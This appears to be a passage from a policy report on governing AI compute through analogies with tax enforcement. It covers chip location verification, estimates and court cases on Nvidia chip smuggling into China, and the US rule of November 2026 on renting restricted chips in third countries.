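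The rule covers much less than the reporting system that tax authorities now have. It is designed to identify Chinese customers, so the European Commission and New York's new office won't learn from it about an American developer's undeclared training run. Like FATCA, the American law that penalises foreign banks, the rule is backed by possible penalties. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This gives Malaysia more reason to cooperate than China, which already faces those chip controls.

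### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify where their exported chips are and to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with the chips. This would make chip companies third-party reporters by law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three permitted methods of verification: inspections, statements by the company, and signals from the chip. A statement by the company is self-reporting, so the bill's value depends heavily on which method the government accepts.

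Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December 2026. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that lawmakers might add it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto. The head of one advocacy group estimated an up to 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

On 30 November, without waiting for Congress, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud providers outside the United States to run software that checks where their chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of what the company has sold.

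The leading technical method measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is unsuitable because people can fake its signals, which often don't get through a data centre's walls anyway. Instead, a "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so

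maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds could come from up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes Guangzhou, or from a nearby chip on a slow network. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is, as long as nobody has copied the chip's identity onto another device. A slow reply or no reply only gives inspectors a reason to visit.

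The location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little without context, and that a customer in Beijing could be using a chip that is where it should be. Location checks and customer checks therefore have to be used together.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost of a system backed by physical inspections "feasible but non-trivial" in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the debate has neglected its shortcomings. It recommends that an independent organisation certified by the government run the servers, to avoid conflicts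 of interest. The Gujarat pollution experiment supports that advice, since auditors reported more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them.

The signals themselves seem to pose little privacy risk. They don't reveal a chip's exact position or the data it is processing, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A central database of who holds which chips is a bigger worry, because foreign spies would want it.

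Foreign buyers may also suspect that a tracking feature has other functions. In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its chips contained location tracking and a remote shutdown feature (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them.

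### Where escape is easier than in tax

A training run that reaches a given capability becomes harder to find each year, unlike a hidden bank account. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two to two and a half years. If better algorithms also halve the compute required every nine months, the cost falls 16-fold in 27 months, so a $140 million run would cost about $9 million. Recent progress may have been faster. This helps smaller actors most, because the leading developers keep building larger models.

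Developers can also make a model more capable after training, for example by giving it more computing power to work through each answer. This doesn't add to its training compute, so a cloud provider that watched only for large training runs would miss the improvement.

A finished model is much easier to hide than the chips that trained it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy may need only a few dozen chips to run, and people can share or steal the file. A tax authority that finds a hidden account can still collect the money, but a government that finds a stolen model can't know whether other copies exist.

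Some buyers also have their own government's protection, and a state that wants its laboratories to have the chips could refuse to admit inspectors. Ansari doubts that any hardware can be fully secure against a state and recommends chips that show signs of tampering, which inspectors would check for, as in nuclear inspections. This would deter a country that had signed a treaty and feared exposure, but would do little about one that hadn't signed.

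Finally, tax authorities can tolerate some failure. If they collect 98 percent of what people owe, the missing 2 percent does limited damage. In AI, a single violation could do enormous harm if the model helped someone make a biological weapon. If companies committed 20 serious violations and inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching each one, they would have only a 12 percent chance of catching all 20. Inspectors would also have to catch violations before an attack, since a fine afterward would not undo the harm.

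### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to regulate. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, the policy analyst Dean Ball notes that compute is a cost, so AI developers always want to use less of it for the same result. A threshold gives them another reason to do so. Banks, by contrast, still want to grow even though American law regulates larger banks more strictly.

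Ball sees two bad options. If governments keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon build equally capable models below it. If governments leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry. He prefers adapting existing law and developing voluntary standards for testing models, though he would accept reporting requirements for the very largest training runs.

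Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a threshold should only determine which models to test, and the test results should determine what restrictions follow. Without such a filter, every start-up would have to pay for expensive safety tests. Alternatives such as the number of users can be measured only after release, which may be too late. The article suggests raising the threshold if a new generation of models proves harmless, and covering models below it that are as capable as those above it.

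The reply is convincing about the purpose of a threshold, and the European Commission's power to designate smaller models already works partly this way. Ball is right that any fixed number will become outdated, though this matters least for the leading developers.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues less convincingly that secret training is "vanishingly unlikely" because no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Volkswagen misled American regulators about its diesel cars for more than a year. The number of employees who would know about a frontier run is a better reason to doubt that a company could hide it. Neither reason applies to a laboratory whose government wants the training kept secret.

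### A handful of companies

There are few frontier developers and few companies that could report on them, which makes each one easier to watch. Nvidia has had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI chips, so a reporting duty on Nvidia alone would cover most sales.

Each company's importance also gives it bargaining power with regulators. The IRS can ruin one tax evader with little effect on the economy. If a regulator took one of six leading developers off the market, millions of customers would complain, and so might the country's own armed forces. The company could also argue that the ban would help a foreign rival take the lead. A regulator that expects this may settle for a much weaker penalty than the law allows.

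The dispute over chip tracking shows how such a company can bargain. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff had told him privately that of course they could do it. Lawmakers had few other places to ask, so a regulator needs its own engineers to judge such claims. It also needs penalties it can realistically use. A substantial daily fine for a missing report is easier to impose on an indispensable company than a ban.

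## Estimates and court cases on chip smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and people have smuggled chips past the controls since at least 2023. This smuggling is the closest thing so far to direct evidence of evasion in AI. The evidence has the same weakness as the evidence on tax, because it covers only the cases that investigators and journalists discover.

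### Counting diverted and resold chips

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which concluded that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, which was generally lawful.

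Epoch AI combined two separate estimates, one of chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and one of chips resold in China. The two numbers should roughly match, because a smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and someone in China has to acquire it.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed publicly alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The 12 cases involve about 157,000 chips. Many of these are newer and faster than the H100, so their combined computing power equals that of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 percent of that total. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips.

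The list could overstate smuggling, because courts have tested few of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case arrived. Megaspeed seems to be missing 50,000 chips, and Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from none to all of them arrived. It also discounted the whole list by about 20 percent to allow for inaccurate reporting.

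The list also omits undiscovered schemes. To allow for these, Epoch AI assumed a detection rate with a median of about 25 percent and a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent. (A note in the same report gives the upper end as 60 percent.) It then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. The median result was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second estimate starts from the market in China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It guessed that dealers handle about 82 percent of the trade and scaled the result up to include buyers who arrange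 their own imports. For example, if 75 dealers each sold 1,500 chips, dealer sales would be 112,500 chips and total smuggling would be about 137,000.

Epoch AI's resale estimate allowed for much larger dealers during part of 2025. In April of that year, the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between then and July. The estimate came to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

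Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. Both rely heavily on press investigations, and some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the interval should probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### What the detection rate does to the total

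A rough version of the diversion estimate shows how much depends on the detection rate. Take three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the rest, then apply the 20 percent discount. That leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents that reached China and that someone discovered. The total is then

all smuggled chips = discovered chips ÷ detection rate

| Detection rate | All smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) |
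|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

These results span nearly all of Epoch AI's interval for diversion, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. The facts of a single case matter less. At a 25 percent detection rate, the total would fall to about 440,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and rise to about 790,000 if all of them did.

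Epoch AI based its median partly on research into other crimes, which suggested detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It considered these better comparisons than drug smuggling. It also argued that detection is easier than interception, since catching a regular smuggler can reveal earlier shipments.

The figure of 660,000 is therefore not evidence that chip smugglers escape as often as tax evaders do, because Epoch AI started from that assumption. If the authorities and the press had discovered 80 percent of all smuggling, Epoch AI would have had the same list of cases to work from.

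The resale estimate is a partial check because it doesn't use the detection rate. If smugglers brought in 700,000 H100-equivalents, then the 150,000 that were discovered are 21 percent of the total, close to the figure from tax research. But the resale interval is wide enough to be compatible with any detection rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

Tax research also offers detection rates that could be applied to smuggling. The IRS's random auditors noticed at most about 2 percent of the hidden foreign accounts that Guyton and colleagues could check. If smuggled chips were detected at that rate, smugglers would have moved 7.5 million H100-equivalents into China, a third of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's figures. Smuggling on that scale could hardly go unnoticed because so few companies make the chips, whereas offshore wealth has no such physical limit.

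### Other estimates and trade records

Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but well within its range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives the figures as Epoch AI reports them, in H100-equivalents with 90 percent intervals.

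| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the kind of chip they assume was smuggled, rather than the number. For 2024, CNAS estimated 136,000 chips and Epoch AI 169,000, but Epoch AI assumed that more of them were recent models. The estimates broadly agree, but this is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model and several of its ranges from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as its starting point.

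C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, counted only the purchases and shipments it could document. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, usually as part of much larger contracts. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

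That is about half a percent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Unlike Epoch AI's totals, they show that some restricted chips reached state-linked institutions.

Another approach, which economists first used to study tariffs, is to compare two countries' customs records. Every legal shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. More goods were missing from China's import records when the Chinese tax on them was higher. The gap was about 3 percent larger for each additional percentage point of tax.

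Researchers could make the same comparison between recorded exports and imports of chips. Export controls give the seller a reason to hide a shipment, but the Chinese buyer has little to fear from declaring it, so smuggling should make recorded imports exceed recorded exports.

Such a gap can have innocent causes. Two customs offices may classify the same server differently, and goods that travel through a third country may appear under different partners in the two sets of records. Fisman and Wei could largely set these problems aside because they compared hundreds of products with different tax rates, and ordinary record-keeping errors should not rise with the tax. A single large gap for one country would not allow that comparison. A stronger test would check whether the gap widened for restricted chips after Washington tightened the controls but stayed the same for similar unrestricted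 hardware.

### The Supermicro case

The American company Supermicro builds servers that contain Nvidia chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, contractor Ting-Wei Sun and a former sales manager in Taiwan with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The US government tightened its chip controls that month.

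Prosecutors allege that the group sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia that couldn't have used so many, and that brokers moved most of them to China. They also allege that the group falsified records and showed auditors dummy servers. Epoch AI notes that the indictment gives a specific value, $510 million, only for servers that reached China in April and May 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break the export controls. His sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prosecutors have not charged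 Supermicro itself. According to Constantin, the company denied in August that any of its current top managers knew of the diversion.

A guilty plea leads to a conviction without a trial, but only for the person who makes it. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a smuggling scheme existed. It doesn't establish that Liaw took part, and no jury has yet examined the $2.5 billion figure.

A government inspector who checks where chips are by counting labelled machines can be fooled by decoys, as the auditors allegedly were. A location check that verifies each chip's identity electronically would be harder to fool in this way.

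### Megaspeed and other open cases

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that this hardware contained at least 136,000 chips, whereas Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing chips is the difference between the two. This estimate is based on journalism, not an indictment, and doesn't show where the chips went.

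In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. Commerce had begun looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. No charges against Megaspeed had become public by early December 2026.

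On 23 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules, and the bureau will normally refuse to grant one. The six include Megaspeed's parent company and a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the bureau cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred.

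Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. C4ADS has traced the company to a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, but this does not prove smuggling.

The bureau can list a company on far less evidence than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. Even so, the listing came nearly two years or more after the investigation began, and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

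The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. One of the most recent defendants is the owner of a Californian technology company. FBI agents believe that he sold servers to the Chinese government, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He faces three counts, and the accusation remains unproven. In a Texas case, one defendant was awaiting sentencing and two were in custody awaiting further proceedings as of January 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

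Singapore has brought its own case under its fraud laws. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a fifth person on 13 November over the purchase of 917 servers. Hsiao's *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had also charged four companies by July, and says the servers "may have contained" restricted chips.

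The American government has responded to diversion through Southeast Asia with a wider licensing rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and certain reports are filed. Smugglers could shift to countries the rule doesn't cover, just as money moved to tax havens that hadn't signed treaties when others signed one at a time. India appears in C4ADS's shipping records but is not among the five countries, although the Commerce Secretary can add to the list.

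### Smuggled chips and hidden training runs

Smuggling is very profitable. Epoch AI suggests chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler might gain 50 to 100 percent of a shipment's value. The maximum civil penalty is twice that value. By the logic of the 1972 model of tax evasion, smuggling is worthwhile if the chance of incurring the full penalty is below 25 to 50 percent, ignoring costs and the risk of prison. The chance of incurring that penalty is probably much lower than Epoch AI's 25 percent detection rate, because a newspaper can expose a scheme without anyone paying a fine, and a broker in Asia may be beyond the reach of American courts.

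A frontier developer that failed to report a training run would have much less to gain than a chip smuggler. Notifying the European Commission or publishing a safety framework costs little compared with a $140 million run, although the duties that follow may cost more. The developer also has offices, customers and bank accounts that a court can reach, while a broker can close one company and open another. Thousands of employees might know about a frontier run, whereas prosecutors have charged only three people in the Supermicro case.

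The methods of concealment would differ too. A smuggler has to hide who ends up with the chips, while a large American developer can buy hundreds of thousands of chips openly and needs to hide only how a small fraction of them were used for three months. Customs data and location checks wouldn't reveal that use, so even an accurate detection rate for smuggling shouldn't be applied to undeclared training runs.

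The evidence is more informative about Chinese laboratories. In theory, 660,000 H100-equivalents could run 22 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting a little over three months. But dealers sell many of the chips in small lots. A buyer with 300 H100s would need more than two and a half years for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and one with 2,000 would need about five months. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations therefore matter most, since they involve enough chips for a frontier run if a single buyer obtained them.

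All the diversion cases Epoch AI found went through middlemen, but this may be partly because such cases are easier to find. Dealers have to advertise, and brokers leave invoices with several companies. A state-backed laboratory that arranged its own imports through a few trusted staff would be much harder for a journalist or an American investigator to discover.

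## Renting restricted chips in third countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that wanted restricted Nvidia chips could usually rent them lawfully in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan instead of smuggling them. This is the closest thing in AI to offshore tax structuring, because the developer uses an asset that a company in another country owns.

### How renting worked

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 advanced chips and leases them for five years to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer. Engineers in Beijing can then send code and data over the internet, train a model on the chips in Malaysia, and download the finished model without anyone shipping a chip to China.

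The subsidiary couldn't have bought the chips unless the exporter had a licence. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, exporters have needed one to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. That was already a look-through rule, but it applied to the company acquiring the chips, not the one using them.

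The gap dates from 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its export regulations didn't apply to computing power supplied through the cloud, a position it confirmed in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that an export meant sending hardware or code abroad, and a customer who only used a machine remotely received neither.

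Chinese companies made these deals fairly openly. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H100, so Tencent obtained the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three months. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries.

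### How much computing power China rents

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

The top of the range is a ceiling on what Chinese companies could rent. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips added worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million. Removing the chips that American frontier laboratories use left 11 million, and adjusting for buyers grouped as "other" in the sales data brought the figure to 9 million. To reach that ceiling, Chinese companies would have had to rent every one of these chips.

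The 670,000 figure comes from press reports of deals, and King thinks it is probably close to the truth if those reports are accurate. The reports could overstate current use if they include capacity that isn't running yet, or understate it if journalists missed some deals. King cites a separate simulation by the newsletter ChinaTalk that produced an estimate of about 1 million, which would increase the computing power available to China by at least 80 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000, so renting may have supplied as much as smuggling did.

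Another approach is to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies use and subtract what they own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but described the method as less precise than counting chips. A 25 percent error in that total would be 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than King's lower figure.

A cloud provider could answer much of this from its billing records, but King knows of no provider that shares its figure with the public or the US government. As a result, the US government has had less information about Chinese customers of American chips than tax authorities now get about foreign bank accounts.

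### From country caps to a rule on renting

The Biden administration responded by limiting how many chips most countries could import. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some closed models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that countries in the middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could each import chips totaling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to double that by aligning its controls with America's, and cloud companies vetted by the US government could build there without their chips counting toward the cap.

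These caps would have limited how many chips a Malaysian data centre had available to rent out, whoever the customer was. A deal the size of Tencent's would have used about two-thirds of one country's allowance. But Tencent's deal was for chips in Japan, one of the close allies that had no cap.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule had moved the 2023 requirement about Chinese parent companies into a different part of the regulations, so some exporters wondered whether that requirement had lapsed too. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it had not. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese firms abroad may have bought Nvidia's newest chips without a licence, although Trump administration officials disputed that there had been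 a gap.

Meanwhile, the government had begun to address remote use. Licence terms for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, required buyers to screen remote users and block prohibited ones. The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote access. Renting was still lawful when King wrote in May.

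The rule that finally restricted these rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

### The parts of the November rule

The rule requires a licence for the export or transfer of the chips, not for the rental contract. It covers data centres that serve customers from China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Most parts of the rule have a counterpart in tax.

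| Part of the rule | What it does | Tax counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate-parent test | Covers a customer anywhere in the world if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country | Banks' duty to report the people who control a shell company |
| Limit of 12 million TPP | Exempts data centres that supply less than this, about 760 H100s | The $250,000 balance below which banks can skip companies' older accounts |
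| Linked data centres | Adds up sites that work as a unified whole | The minimum tax, which adds up revenue across a group |
| Later changes of use | Requires a licence if a data centre starts supplying such customers after the chips arrive | Yearly bank reports, in place of a single check when an account opens |
| Knowledge | Applies only if the company knows how the data centre will use the chips | Criminal tax evasion, where prosecutors must prove intent |
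| 90-day period | Gives existing suppliers until 17 February 2027 to get a licence | Amnesties for people with undeclared accounts |
| Recommender exception | Exempts systems that suggest products or posts | The exemption for "active" companies in bank reporting |
| Five-country licences | Requires a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | The sanctions that the G20 threatened against tax havens in 2009 |

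The aggregation rule adds up linked data centres, but it doesn't seem to add up what one customer rents from unconnected operators. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten companies and stay under the limit at every site. The developer would struggle to train one large model that way, because connecting the sites to share the work would probably make them "linked". Renting from separate companies suits smaller jobs better, such as running a finished model for customers or testing many ideas at once.

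Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the sites count as linked, and to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That is ordinary compliance advice, but an operator could use the same separation to stay below the limit.

The ultimate-parent test depends on where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can't pass it, but a new, independent company set up there by founders who left Beijing might. BIS expects ownership checks that are broader than the test, so an exporter may find that a customer has a large Chinese shareholder but doesn't trigger the licence requirement.

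Companies can't escape the knowledge requirement just by not asking questions. Under American export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness from deliberate ignorance. But an exporter that asks and receives a convincing lie has a good defence. Exports to the five countries need a licence whatever the exporter knows about remote users, so BIS can question a Malaysian buyer before any chips leave. It can't do the same with a Japanese buyer, because an exporter that knows of no Chinese customer can ship to Japan without a licence.

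The recommender exception may be the hardest to enforce. BIS reasons that software that recommends videos or products doesn't pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommendation systems and also train language models, and the same chips can do both. The operator must either know what the chips are doing or rely on the customer's description, as banks do when a company declares itself active.

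The rule also seems to miss rentals inside the United States, because it covers exports and transfers abroad, and a chip in a Virginia data centre never leaves the country. A Chinese company that rents the chip may still face other restrictions. The United States leaves a similar gap in tax oversight by staying out of the Common Reporting Standard.

Existing suppliers that carry on without a licence are threatened with "future export restrictions". That should worry an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips much more than one that already has all the chips it wants and has leased them to a Chinese customer for several years. The Carnegie Endowment says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, so some operators could be in the second position.

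### The 50 percent ownership rule

BIS had tried to close a related gap in September 2025. The bureau's Entity List of restricted parties then had more than 3,400 names, according to Kharon, a firm that researches corporate ownership, but a listed company could still buy American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The new "Affiliates Rule" automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties.

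The rule adds listed companies' stakes together and counts indirect ownership. If two listed companies each own 30 percent of a chip reseller in Singapore, the reseller is restricted. Kharon expected the rule to cover thousands of subsidiaries that appeared on few government screening lists, including hundreds in places such as the EU, Britain and Singapore. A listed company could still avoid the rule by limiting its stake to 49 percent, though BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign.

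The rule was in force for less than six weeks before being suspended from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China said it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, citing the latest trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). The matching dates suggest that both governments were treating their controls as part of a trade truce. Washington similarly weakened the global minimum tax by negotiating an exemption for American companies.

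The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because the ultimate-parent requirement already covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For other controlled goods, BIS has to find and name each subsidiary, and a listed company can form new ones faster than BIS can do this.

### Objections and past deals

BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so the industry's formal response is still to come. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP limit and the method of adding up sites to be among the main issues. Data-centre operators have a lot to lose. The Carnegie Endowment cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's data-centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030.

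Allowing some rentals could also preserve American influence over Chinese developers. An operator that depends on American suppliers can disconnect a Chinese customer if the US government insists, but the government cannot switch off chips smuggled into China. If the rule pushes developers from renting to smuggling, the United States loses that influence. However, a developer keeps any model it has already trained, so disconnecting it later may achieve little.

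The rule's claims about past deals could cause more trouble. BIS commented on the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The government could argue that those opinions were about selling a service, and that chips bought for a data centre dedicated to one Chinese company were really destined for that company, so they needed a licence under rules in force since 2023.

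This uncertainty could discourage operators from applying for licences, because they would have to disclose deals that the government might consider illegal. An operator might instead quietly end its Chinese contracts and never apply, much as most Americans who began reporting foreign accounts in 2009 did so without using the official amnesty. More operators would probably come forward if the government promised not to penalise past rentals that they fully disclosed.

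China objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that they were friendly but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. After what happened to the Affiliates Rule, operators may reasonably wonder whether this rule will last, and delay expensive changes until they know.

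### How to tell whether renting has stopped

The rule is too new to judge, and existing suppliers have until February to get a licence. Their applications could give the government its first official count of large Chinese rentals. Tencent's deal in Japan is about 45 times the limit, so its provider should apply unless it ends the contract or Tencent uses the chips only for recommender systems. The rule isn't working if operators keep well-known Chinese customers without applying for a licence.

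A fall in rentals in Malaysia wouldn't be enough to show that the rule worked, since the business could move to other countries, as offshore deposits did. Researchers would need to know how many chip-hours providers sold to Chinese-owned customers in each country, including the United States, before and after the rule. They should also look for rentals clustered just below 12 million TPP. The figures from before the rule need to be collected soon, because no one seems to have done so and providers may not keep detailed usage records for long.

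If Chinese customers hid their renting, they would disappear from operators' records, but the data centres would use as much electricity as before, and newly formed companies with unclear owners would take over the leases. Some of those companies could be genuine, so investigators would have to trace who paid them and who logged in. An operator that replaced a Chinese customer with a well-known bank or university would raise much less suspicion.

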